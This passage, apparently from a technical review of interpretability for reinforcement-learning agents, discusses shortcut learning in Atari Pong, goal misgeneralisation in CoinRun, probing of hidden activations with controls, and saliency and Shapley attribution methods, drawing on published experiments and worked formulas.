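Networks can also fail after changes that seem to have no bearing on the task. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch to run faster. They warn that small differences in implementation, or even in how random numbers are generated, prevent agents trained in one version from playing directly in another. A fall in score therefore shows that the policy is sensitive to something in the change. Identifying what it is sensitive to takes a more specific experiment, such as freezing the opponent when its position matters.

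The rewritten games in *JAXtari* also allow changes that HackAtari can't make, such as moving Kangaroo's ladders or turning bonuses into penalties. HackAtari can alter only what the console keeps in memory, so most of its variations disable some part of the game. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again did worse under most kinds of change. Other researchers have begun to run similar tests. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains agents on 13 original Atari games and then evaluates them on HackAtari variations.

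### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The best-known demonstration before Pong used CoinRun, a platform game where the agent dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agents still handled the obstacles well, so their skill had carried over to the new levels even though their apparent goal of reaching the coin had not.

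Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent shows it if, in changed conditions, it still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that something pursuing a reward function would produce the trajectory, averaged over many possible reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a policy pursuing nothing in particular would produce it, averaged over such policies. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the test reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

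In a small gridworld, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location was calculated to be goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and moved at random elsewhere. This calculation is impractical in large environments, so most claims of goal misgeneralisation rest on judgement about what the agent seems to be doing.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal under the new conditions. Its definition applies to any learning system and doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally. A finding of goal misgeneralisation therefore describes behaviour and doesn't establish what the hidden activations contain.

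In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues looked beyond behaviour by comparing their CoinRun agent's policy with its value function. The value estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level and did not discernibly change when a coin was present. They then made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it, away from the place its value function rated highest. The policy had learned something like "move right" and the value function something like "reach the wall". In training, both matched "get the coin", so the difference between them did not show up in the score.

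### Strong agents with weak world models

Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts future observations from past observations and actions. They repeatedly play the real game, update the model on that experience, and train their policy on play simulated by the model. A high score is not enough to conclude that the model has learned how the game works.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* by reproducing five such agents, freezing each one's final world model, and training a new policy from scratch inside it. They then measured how well the new policies played the real game.

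| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When an independent Pong policy controlled play inside the models, Lu and colleagues saw balls vanish, reverse direction for no reason or pass through paddles. Across the 26 games of Atari 100k, the new policies did worse than the originals on 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. They left out DIAMOND because it requires so much computation. Each result comes from a single training seed per agent, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the pattern across agents and games is hard to attribute to chance.

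Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model can help without being a reliable simulator. During training, it may only need to generate useful variations on the policy's recent play, while new experience keeps correcting it. Similarly, the corridor agents that Suau studied only needed representations that worked along their usual paths. The original policies produced consistent-looking play inside their own models, which fits this account. But the account is partial at best, because when the researchers froze the models partway through training and let the policies keep learning, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, while Simulus did not and STORM showed no steady trend.

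They also added a training penalty for errors in the part of the image that contains the ball. The ball covers very few pixels, so a model can probably predict most of the screen well even if it predicts the ball badly. In a comparison with three seeds per model, the penalty raised the Pong scores of new policies by 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs. Even so, the best new policy averaged −1.0.

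The experiment shows only that a high score is weak evidence that an agent could predict the game in situations it doesn't normally reach. It doesn't show that the original policies lacked information about the game, since an agent that scores 20 in Pong must be getting the information it needs from somewhere, whether the ball or the opponent.

### Does more varied training remove the problem?

If shortcuts arise because two cues coincide in training, the obvious remedy is to include training situations where they differ. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and more randomisation helped further.

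However, the variety has to separate the goal from the cues that coincide with it. CoinRun's automatically generated levels varied in layout and obstacles, but this did not separate the coin from the end of the level. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

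Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose training episodes were too short to give it enough variety. The agent collected apples in a gridworld while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. During training on 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then encountered situations without monsters.

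In each case, the researchers knew which cues to separate. Nobody had planned the link between ball and paddle in Pong as a test, and agents played the game for years before Delfosse and colleagues noticed it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. During training, an adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that it earns much less than the best possible policy would. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the search favors those levels.

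A policy within ε of the best achievable worst-case regret is provably also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. Real training methods only approximate such a policy. In gridworld experiments, they produced less goal misgeneralisation than training on a fixed random mixture of levels, but didn't always prevent it. The guarantee also assumes that some of the available levels separate the cues and that the reward is correct on those levels. Ordinary Pong has no setting that stops the opponent, so an adversary choosing among its existing starting positions could never have created a test with a stationary opponent.

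More varied training and testing therefore weaken premise 2 for the cues they separate. A high score on levels with randomly placed coins is evidence that an agent looks for the coin. The argument still applies to any pair of cues that agree across all the levels, and researchers have no complete list of such pairs.

### How far the Atari results carry over

Shortcuts work unusually well in Atari games. The same program runs every time and opponents follow fixed rules, so two cues can agree almost perfectly over millions of frames. Cues in a robot's camera images are likely to be noisier, which should make some shortcuts less effective, although a richer scene also offers more shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that results from such stylised games may not transfer to realistic settings.

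Shah and colleagues describe similar failures. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included its past rewards. They also prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten examples of arithmetic problems that each had two unknown values to ask about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher generated the question "What's 6?" before answering.

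These cases make it unlikely that the problem is limited to Atari, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. Langosco and colleagues altered their environments to create the ambiguity, and several of Shah and colleagues' examples were also designed to show the problem. The Gopher example involves prompting rather than reinforcement learning, and the model is several generations old. Pong is stronger evidence in one respect, because the shortcut was already in a standard benchmark that researchers had used for a decade. We still need a test of many agents on changes chosen without regard to whether the agents would fail.

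## Probing for information in hidden activations

The Pong experiments did not show whether agents that depend on the opponent's paddle also keep track of the ball. One way to find out is to train a probe to predict the ball's height from the agents' hidden activations. If a probe predicts a property accurately on new data, that property is decodable from the activations, whether or not the agent uses it. Most of the debate about probing comes from research on language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 studies of word representations.

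### How to train and test a probe

1. Freeze the agent, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Let it play. At every step, record the activations h of one layer and the true value y of the property, which the game's program supplies.
3. Divide whole episodes, not individual frames, into training, validation and test sets.
4. Train the probe on the training episodes, and use the validation episodes to choose its settings.
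5. Score it on the test episodes.

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the agent holds a key, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average cross-entropy loss over N examples, usually with a penalty on large weights:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

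Suppose a layer has two units with activations 2 and 0.5, and the probe has weights 1.5 and −1 and b = −1. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82. This example contributes a loss of 0.20 if the agent holds the key and 1.70 if it doesn't. For a property with several possible values, a softmax replaces σ. For a numerical property, such as the ball's height, the probe outputs the weighted sum itself, and training minimises the squared error.

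Splitting by frame inflates the score because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If frame 500 is in the test set and frames 499 and 501 are in the training set, the probe has practically trained on the test example.

The inflation is worst for properties that stay constant throughout an episode. Suppose we record 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, each in a different maze, and label each episode by tossing a coin. The coin has no effect on the game, so no probe should beat 50%. But if the activations from each maze form a tight cluster in a layer of 512 units, a linear probe can fit almost any assignment of labels to the 100 clusters, because it has more weights than there are clusters. If we split the frames at random, every maze appears in both the training and test sets, and the probe can score close to 100% by recognising the maze. If we hold out whole episodes, its score falls to about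 50%.

Correlated frames also reduce a dataset's effective size. In the maze example, 100,000 frames supply only 100 independent labels. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimate that 40,000 independent examples are enough to keep a linear probe's accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best possible when the representation has 4,096 dimensions. This figure is not a guarantee, because their formula undercounts the possible probes. It multiplies the number of weights by the number of values each can take, when it should raise the number of values to the power of the number of weights. In their experiments on language, though, datasets of the recommended sizes were large enough to detect differences between probes at least 80% of the time.

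### Controls and selectivity

A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. In the seven-cell corridor, the agent has the key in seven of the nine observations on its usual route, so always guessing that it has the key is right 78% of the time. Researchers therefore report the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, and they usually need stronger controls as well.

One useful comparison for a probe is an untrained network with the same design as the agent's but random weights. If the probe does equally well on both networks, training has not made the property easier to decode. Random layers can preserve a surprising amount of information. In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) put about 80% of their navigation agent's trainable weights in its visual network, because otherwise the agent could do the task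 with a visual network that was random and frozen.

Another control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If it predicts the property just as well, the network's layers haven't made the property easier to decode. For an agent with memory, the comparison can also show that the network has retained information from earlier steps. For example, the hidden activations may reveal whether the agent took the key earlier when the current observation doesn't.

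A control task measures how much the probe could achieve by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigns each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a game has 200 rooms and we want to know whether an agent's activations reveal which rooms are dangerous. For the control task, we toss a coin once for each room and use the result as its label in every episode. These figures are invented:

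| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92% | 61% | 31 points |
| With a hidden layer | 95% | 88% | 7 points |

The larger probe is more accurate, but much of its score could come from memorising rooms. Similarly, when Hewitt and Liang probed for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy.

However, low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on the control task, a selectivity of 19.80 points. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that the representations themselves may make random labels easy to decode. The same could happen in the game. If 512 hidden units clearly identify which of the 200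 rooms the agent is in, even a linear probe can fit any labelling of the rooms, for the same reason that it could label the mazes.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are unlike real ones. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best model for the task simply memorises the labels. They propose instead comparing the information in a representation before and after applying a fixed function to it. Belinkov reports that later work found this approach nearly equivalent to using control tasks. Selectivity is better used to flag a suspect probe than to measure how much information a layer contains.

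Probes trained on an agent's episodes need controls for time and place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers an example from language research. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer. Transplanting states from early in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state occurs. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the shuffled control.

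For the corridor, we would shuffle the key labels among observations from the same cell. But in the data, the agent always has the key from cell 3 onwards, so shuffling those labels would change nothing. To learn whether its activations in cell 6 encode having the key, we have to place it there without the key.

### What high and low accuracy establish

High accuracy on held-out episodes, well above the controls, is evidence that a property can be decoded from a given layer on a given kind of data. It doesn't show that the network encodes that property separately from others that correlate with it. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996 in random play. If an agent's activations encoded only the paddle's height, a linear probe could still account for 0.996² = 99.2% of the variation in the ball's height. To find out which height the activations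 encode, the researcher has to test on frames where the two heights differ, for example with a stationary opponent.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a probe can miss information that is present. Suppose two hidden units each take the value 0 or 1, and an enemy is present exactly when their values differ. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a probe with a small hidden layer can classify all four. Belinkov quotes researchers who treated low accuracy as a sign that the information was missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists that inference among the inappropriate uses of probes.

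More powerful probes are less likely to miss information, and Pimentel and colleagues favour the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. But an Atari screen already contains the position of every visible object, so a powerful enough probe could work out those positions from the pixels without the agent's network. A linear probe is more useful here because it tests only whether the network has arranged the information so that one weighted sum can extract it. Reporting results from both kinds of probe would show whether a low linear score comes from missing information or from a format that a linear probe can't read.

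With good controls, probes can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Belinkov concludes that they don't support absolute claims about the quality of a representation. To use a probe, a researcher must also name the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can be used to look for features without labels.

### Do probe scores go with performance?

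*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) made probing Atari agents much easier by providing labels for 22 games. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, and the games' programmers stored facts such as the ball's position in particular bytes. Anand and colleagues used annotated versions of the games' code to find these bytes and turned them into about 300 labelled variables. They trained each linear probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000, after removing frames that appeared in both sets.

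The table shows average F1 scores for four games. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses. The unsupervised network learned to distinguish pairs of consecutive frames from other pairs. The supervised network trained directly on the labels, so its scores are a rough upper limit.

| Game | Most common value | Untrained network | Unsupervised network | Supervised network |
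|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Bowling | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Boxing | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

In Breakout, the untrained network achieves nearly half of the unsupervised network's improvement over the simplest guess. Without that control, readers would have credited training with information that random layers preserve anyway.

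None of these networks learned from rewards. Anand and colleagues used game-playing agents only to collect frames, so their scores compare ways of learning representations and don't measure what a trained agent represents. Later work has used the benchmark in the same way. For example, *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023) tests its method on 19 of the games with frames from random play. The labels would work equally well for probing agents.

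Anand and colleagues didn't establish whether networks with higher probe scores make better agents. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), with nine pretrained networks on nine Atari games. They trained one linear probe to predict whether a reward occurs in a given state and another to predict a fully trained agent's action. They then froze each network and trained a new agent's output layers on top of it for about two hours of play, repeating this with ten seeds.

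The reward probe predicted performance well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between reward F1 and interquartile mean score across the nine published pairs. The action probe did worse, with reported correlations of 0.57 for the median score and 0.39 for the interquartile mean. Each probe took 10 minutes to train, compared with 8 to 12 hours for an agent, so the reward probe could be a quick way to choose between pretrained networks.

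The reward probe misses some large differences in agents' performance, however. Two networks of the same size had almost identical reward F1 scores (67.4 and 67.7 out of 100), but agents built on them scored 0.50 and 0.83 on the human-normalised scale. Nine networks are also a small sample, and many of them differ in only a few design choices. Zhang and colleagues add that the probe can't rank networks if rewards are so easy to predict that even random features are enough.

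Their result covers networks that finish training before the agent starts. de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, probed networks that had learned alongside the policy. Their agents solve a 3 by 3 sliding puzzle whose tiles form a picture. Each run draws its pictures from a fixed pool. A larger pool makes the puzzle harder to see but leaves its rules unchanged. After training, a linear probe predicted the arrangement of the tiles from the frozen visual network. These are the results for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm:

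| Pictures in the pool | Probe accuracy | Steps to 80% success (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 97.6% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 93.3% | 1.65 |
| 20 | 80.7% | 4.52 |
| 30 | 66.7% | 9.23 |
| 50 | 55.5% | 10 (the limit) |

Across all agents and pool sizes, probe accuracy and the number of steps had a correlation of −0.81. Larger pools could produce this correlation by making both decoding and learning harder, but the relationship also holds among the 11 kinds of agent trained on ten pictures. Their rank correlation is −0.90 using the step counts published with the probe results and −0.70 using those in the main results. The two sets of counts differ for some agents.

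Probe accuracy did not always track learning speed, so it is an imperfect substitute for performance. With ten pictures, adding random colour changes to SAC's training images cut the steps needed to 0.82 million, although probe accuracy was lower, at 89.7%. With one picture, the probe scored at least 99.8% on both SAC and PPO, but PPO needed five times as many steps. The comparison also lacks an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 55.5% accuracy with 50 pictures came from training. It also does not show that better representations caused faster learning, because making progress on the puzzle may itself improve an agent's representation.

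### ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed use of probes alongside reward curves. It introduces ForageWorld, a simulated foraging task on a 96 by 96 grid, of which the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window. The agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Its food is cows, which live in scattered patches that run out as the agent eats and refill slowly. Each episode takes place in a new arena and lasts until the agent dies or reaches 100,000 steps. The reward at each step is 0.5 when health, food, water and energy are all above half of their maximum, and falls by 0.2 for each one that drops below half.

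The agent trained with PPO for 3 billion steps and had a recurrent layer of 512 units as its memory. In most experiments it had an extra output that estimated its position relative to its starting point, and training penalised errors in that estimate. This objective is crucial for interpreting the probe results.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the 512 activations h_t at each step and used ridge regression to decode where the agent had been, or would be, Δt steps away. Ridge regression is a linear probe for numbers with a penalty on large weights. It minimises:

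Σ_t ‖Y_{t+Δt} − (A h_t + b)‖² + α‖A‖²

Y has two coordinates, so A has 2 × 512 weights. They trained a separate probe for each time gap on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the last 25%. This split keeps most neighbouring frames in the same set, but every test arena also appears in training. They varied the number of arenas to check that the probes weren't relying on features of particular arenas. Holding out whole episodes would have been a cleaner test.

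Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured error as the square root of the average squared distance between predicted and true positions, and compared it with a baseline derived from how far the agent moves on average. The probes beat this baseline for positions up to 50–100 steps in the past and future, and improved as the agent trained. Probes for position relative to the agent's own body did no better than chance. The paper plots the errors but doesn't give them as numbers, so the main evidence is that they fall below the baseline.

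Some of the differences they found were invisible in the reward curves:

- Removing 90% of the weights in the recurrent layer left performance about the same but made position easier to decode.
- Without the extra position objective, the probes fell to chance. Performance dropped in large arenas but not in small ones, and the reward curves gave no indication of why.
- Agents that could see only what was in front of them ended with similar performance but searched differently, with denser local exploration early in training.

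The second finding could help someone trying to improve the agent, because it links a drop in performance to missing position information. But the link is only a correlation, and a linear probe that performs at chance doesn't prove that the information is absent. Removing the objective had little effect on how the agents moved, so they may have stored their position in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or managed without it.

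Several other findings came from behaviour alone. Early in each episode, the agent explored in widening loops from its starting point and then began to return directly to food patches. In 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit, it strongly favoured patches that it had visited recently or where it had seen more cows. During training, it stayed near the start until about 20,000 updates and then abruptly began to travel much further. Probes are only one item in the study's set of tools:

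| Target of analysis | Question | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What is the agent pursuing, and how does experience change it? | Models of its decisions, division of behaviour into phases |
| Memory span | How far back does it remember? | Decoding past states, removing memory |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead does it plan? | Decoding future states, changing the extra training objectives |
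| Spatial structure | How does it move around? | Path analysis, measures of where it spends time |
| Network capacity | Is the network the right size for the task? | Varying its size, removing weights |
| Representations | What do its internal states encode? | Decoding, regression on task variables |

The second and third rows treat decoding as a measure of memory and planning, but decoding alone cannot establish either. In a later article, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the decoding of future positions a strong indicator of planning. They point out that nothing in the agent's training rewarded planning or required a world model.

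But an agent's future position can be predictable even if the agent doesn't plan. This agent moves at most a square or so at a time, so its current position and direction already narrow down where it will be 20 steps later, and training explicitly taught it to track its position. An agent that always walks to the nearest lake when thirsty is also predictable from its thirst and the lake's location. A baseline derived from average movement doesn't rule out either explanation. A stronger baseline would predict the agent's future position from its true current position, recent moves, bodily needs and visible surroundings. If the hidden activations still predicted it more accurately, they would have to contain other information, such as a remembered destination, though the agent might not be using that information to choose its route.

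### Information that the agent never uses

This last doubt applies to every probe. One of the corridor networks had a hidden unit that copied the key indicator but had zero weight in the policy head. If we make that weight large, the key starts to affect the agent's actions in cell 6, but the hidden activations for any given observation stay the same. A probe's loss depends on activations and labels, not on the agent's actions, so every probe, linear or not, gets the same score on both versions when we feed them the same observations. Control tasks don't change this.

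Trained networks retain information their task doesn't require. Belinkov describes an experiment on language models in which every training example had the same value of some property, so learning about it couldn't help with the task, but probes could still recover the property. The agent that Déletang and colleagues trained only on closed doors may be a similar case. The agent could see the door, so its activations may well have revealed whether the door was open, though nobody reports having probed them.

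Such information could also matter in situations that the probing data doesn't cover. A unit that encodes the key might affect the corridor agent's actions in cell 1 but not in cell 6. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the agent does, as they have done after probing agents that play Sokoban.

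## Feature attribution and saliency maps

Feature attribution, unlike a probe, starts from one of the agent's outputs, such as the score for moving left, and assigns each part of the input a share of the credit for it. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw these shares as a heat map called a saliency map. A bright region marks pixels that received a large share of the credit, which does not necessarily mean that the agent is looking at the object shown there.

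The meaning of a saliency map depends on which output it explains and on what the method substitutes for a missing feature. The main families of methods differ in both respects.

| Family | What "absent" means | Output usually explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Nothing is absent; each pixel changes by a tiny amount | One action's score, or the value |
| Perturbation | A blur or a patch of plain colour covers a region | All action scores, one action's score, or the value |
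| Object masking | The background colour replaces a whole object | The value of an action, Q |
| Attention | Nothing is absent; the map shows weights inside the network | No particular output |
| Shapley values | The feature takes an average over its possible values | Action probability, return or predicted return |

### From gradients to attention weights

The simplest attribution for pixel x_i is the gradient of an action's score:

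g_i = ∂z_a / ∂x_i

The gradient measures how fast the score z_a changes when a pixel changes slightly. Replacing z_a with the value estimate V explains V instead. Gradients take little compute, but they can miss features that matter. Suppose a score z rises with an enemy's brightness x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so z = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although removing the enemy (x = 0) would lower the score from 1 to 0.

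Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x̄ to the actual input:

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z_a(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the score. But the result now depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black object gets an attribution of 0, because x_i − x̄_i is 0 for all its pixels.

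Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to read and blurred small regions instead. For a region centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M

Here A(I) is a blurred copy of the frame I, M is a mask that fades out with distance from the chosen pixel, and ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel. The region's saliency is half the squared change in the action scores:

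S(i, j) = ½ Σ_a [z_a(I) − z_a(I′)]²

A second map uses the change in V. The method blurs every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, so each map requires 256 altered frames.

This formula can give high saliency to a region that doesn't affect the policy. Suppose four actions have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1, 1 and 0. The ball's saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = 1. If blurring the scoreboard raises all four scores by 2, its saliency is ½ × 4 × 2² = 8. The scoreboard would be the brightest thing on the map, even though the softmax gives the same action probabilities as before. Greydanus and colleagues used scores instead of probabilities because the maps looked sharper.

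Object masking finds whole objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, paints over one object in the background colour, and records the change in an action's value:

S(o) = Q(s, a) − Q(s without o, a)

Removing an object from the screen and measuring how the network's output changes gives one number per object, which is easier to interpret than a saliency map of individual pixels. But a Pong screen without a ball or a paddle may be unlike anything the network saw in training, so the change could reflect the unfamiliar image rather than the importance of the missing object.

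Attention maps require a network with an attention layer. A common design computes a relevance score u_i for each position in the image, converts the scores into weights, and passes on a weighted sum of the features v_i:

w_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j), output = Σ_i w_i v_i

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added an attention module to a standard Atari network and displayed its weights as a saliency map. The modified network performed about as well as the original. They also evaluated the maps on recordings of human play, but agreement with people is weak evidence about the agent. A large weight shows only that a position's features reach the next layer, and later layers may ignore them.

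### Shapley values for a policy with two features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain an agent, we treat its n input features as the players. If v(C) is the output when the agent knows only the features in a set C, feature i receives:

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

The sum covers every set C that leaves out i. It is the average change in the output when feature i joins, over all the orders in which the features could arrive. With two features there are only two orders:

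φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(2)]

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that passes signs at two junctions. The first sign has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and ignores the distances.

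Consider the probability of turning right at the first junction. It is 1 if the car knows both features or only the arrow. If it knows neither, the probability is 0.5, because the car turns right at one of its two junctions. If it knows only the distance, the answer depends on what happens to the missing arrow:

- The conditional approach averages over the situations the agent actually meets with a distance of 10 miles. The first junction is the only one, so the probability is 1. The arrow gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and so does the distance.
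- The marginal approach draws the arrow independently of the distance. It points right half the time, so the probability is 0.5. The arrow gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

The conditional approach therefore gives half the credit to a feature the policy never uses. In Pong, where the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, it would divide the credit between them almost equally, regardless of which one the policy used. The marginal approach would distinguish between them, but only by giving the network combinations that hardly ever occur, such as the ball at the top and the paddle at the bottom. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach because an agent's response to an impossible situation is hard to interpret. The marginal approach seems better for finding shortcuts, since the aim is to learn which of two correlated cues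 the policy uses.

The credit also changes with the output. Suppose the car loses 1 point per turn and gains 10 on arrival. To explain the return from a junction, Beechey and colleagues hide features at that junction only and let the agent act normally everywhere else. With the marginal approach, the credits are:

| Output | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right at the first junction | 0.5 | 0 |
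| Return from the first junction | 0 | 0 |
| Return from the second junction | 5 | 0 |

Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the arrow determines the car's action there but not its return. At the second junction, the correct turn earns 9 and the wrong one takes the car off the map for −1. A random guess would earn 4 on average, so the arrow gets credit for the other 5 points. A predicted return can depend on other features. An observer could use the distance to predict that the car will earn 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second, even though the car ignores the distance. A saliency map of an agent's value head, which predicts return, may therefore highlight features that its policy doesn't use.

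Computing exact Shapley values requires v(C) for all 2ⁿ sets of n features. Twenty features give more than a million sets, and an Atari input has 28,224 numbers. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to predict the output when features are hidden and another to predict the Shapley values directly. They prove that the method gives exact values for the situations the policy visits if the networks are expressive enough and training finds the best solution. In practice it gives approximations, and their errors add to any doubt about what the values mean.

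### What the early maps seemed to show

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to work out the strategies of strong agents. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. The saliency map suggested that as the ball approached, the agent attended to very little besides its own paddle, and not even to the ball. The researchers concluded that it had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. From watching it play, they had thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

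The saliency map doesn't establish that the Pong agent replayed fixed moves. The blur affects only the current frame, and the agent had a recurrent memory, so it could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames. Changing the ball's course would distinguish the two explanations, since only an agent that worked out the path would adjust, but the analysis didn't include that test. The still-opponent tests by Blüml and colleagues support the idea that Pong agents overfit to the opponent, but they suggest that the agents rely on the opponent's paddle rather than on fixed moves. Maps can also make an agent seem more reliable than it is. The PPO agents' maps marked the ball and both paddles, yet the agents failed without a visible opponent.

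Greydanus and colleagues had better evidence from a cue they planted. They marked the top of each frame with "hint pixels" that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random hints. The two groups looked the same in play, but in all three games tested, the maps clearly distinguished the agents that had learned to use the hints. The maps also helped 31 students who compared videos of a hint-using Breakout agent and a control. The number who judged the control's strategy more robust rose from 11 without maps to 18 with them. So the method can expose a crude shortcut in a fixed part of the screen. Pong's shortcut is harder to spot because a good player might also reasonably watch the opponent's paddle.

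In 2020, another team applied attribution to a hidden layer of an agent trained on CoinRun. They calculated integrated gradients from the layer's activations to the value estimate, using zero activations as the baseline, and grouped the layer's channels into a few features, which corresponded to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The maps helped explain odd moments in play, such as when the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

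This team then tested its interpretation by editing the network's weights so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen feature. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and counted the failures caused by each hazard:

| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
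| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

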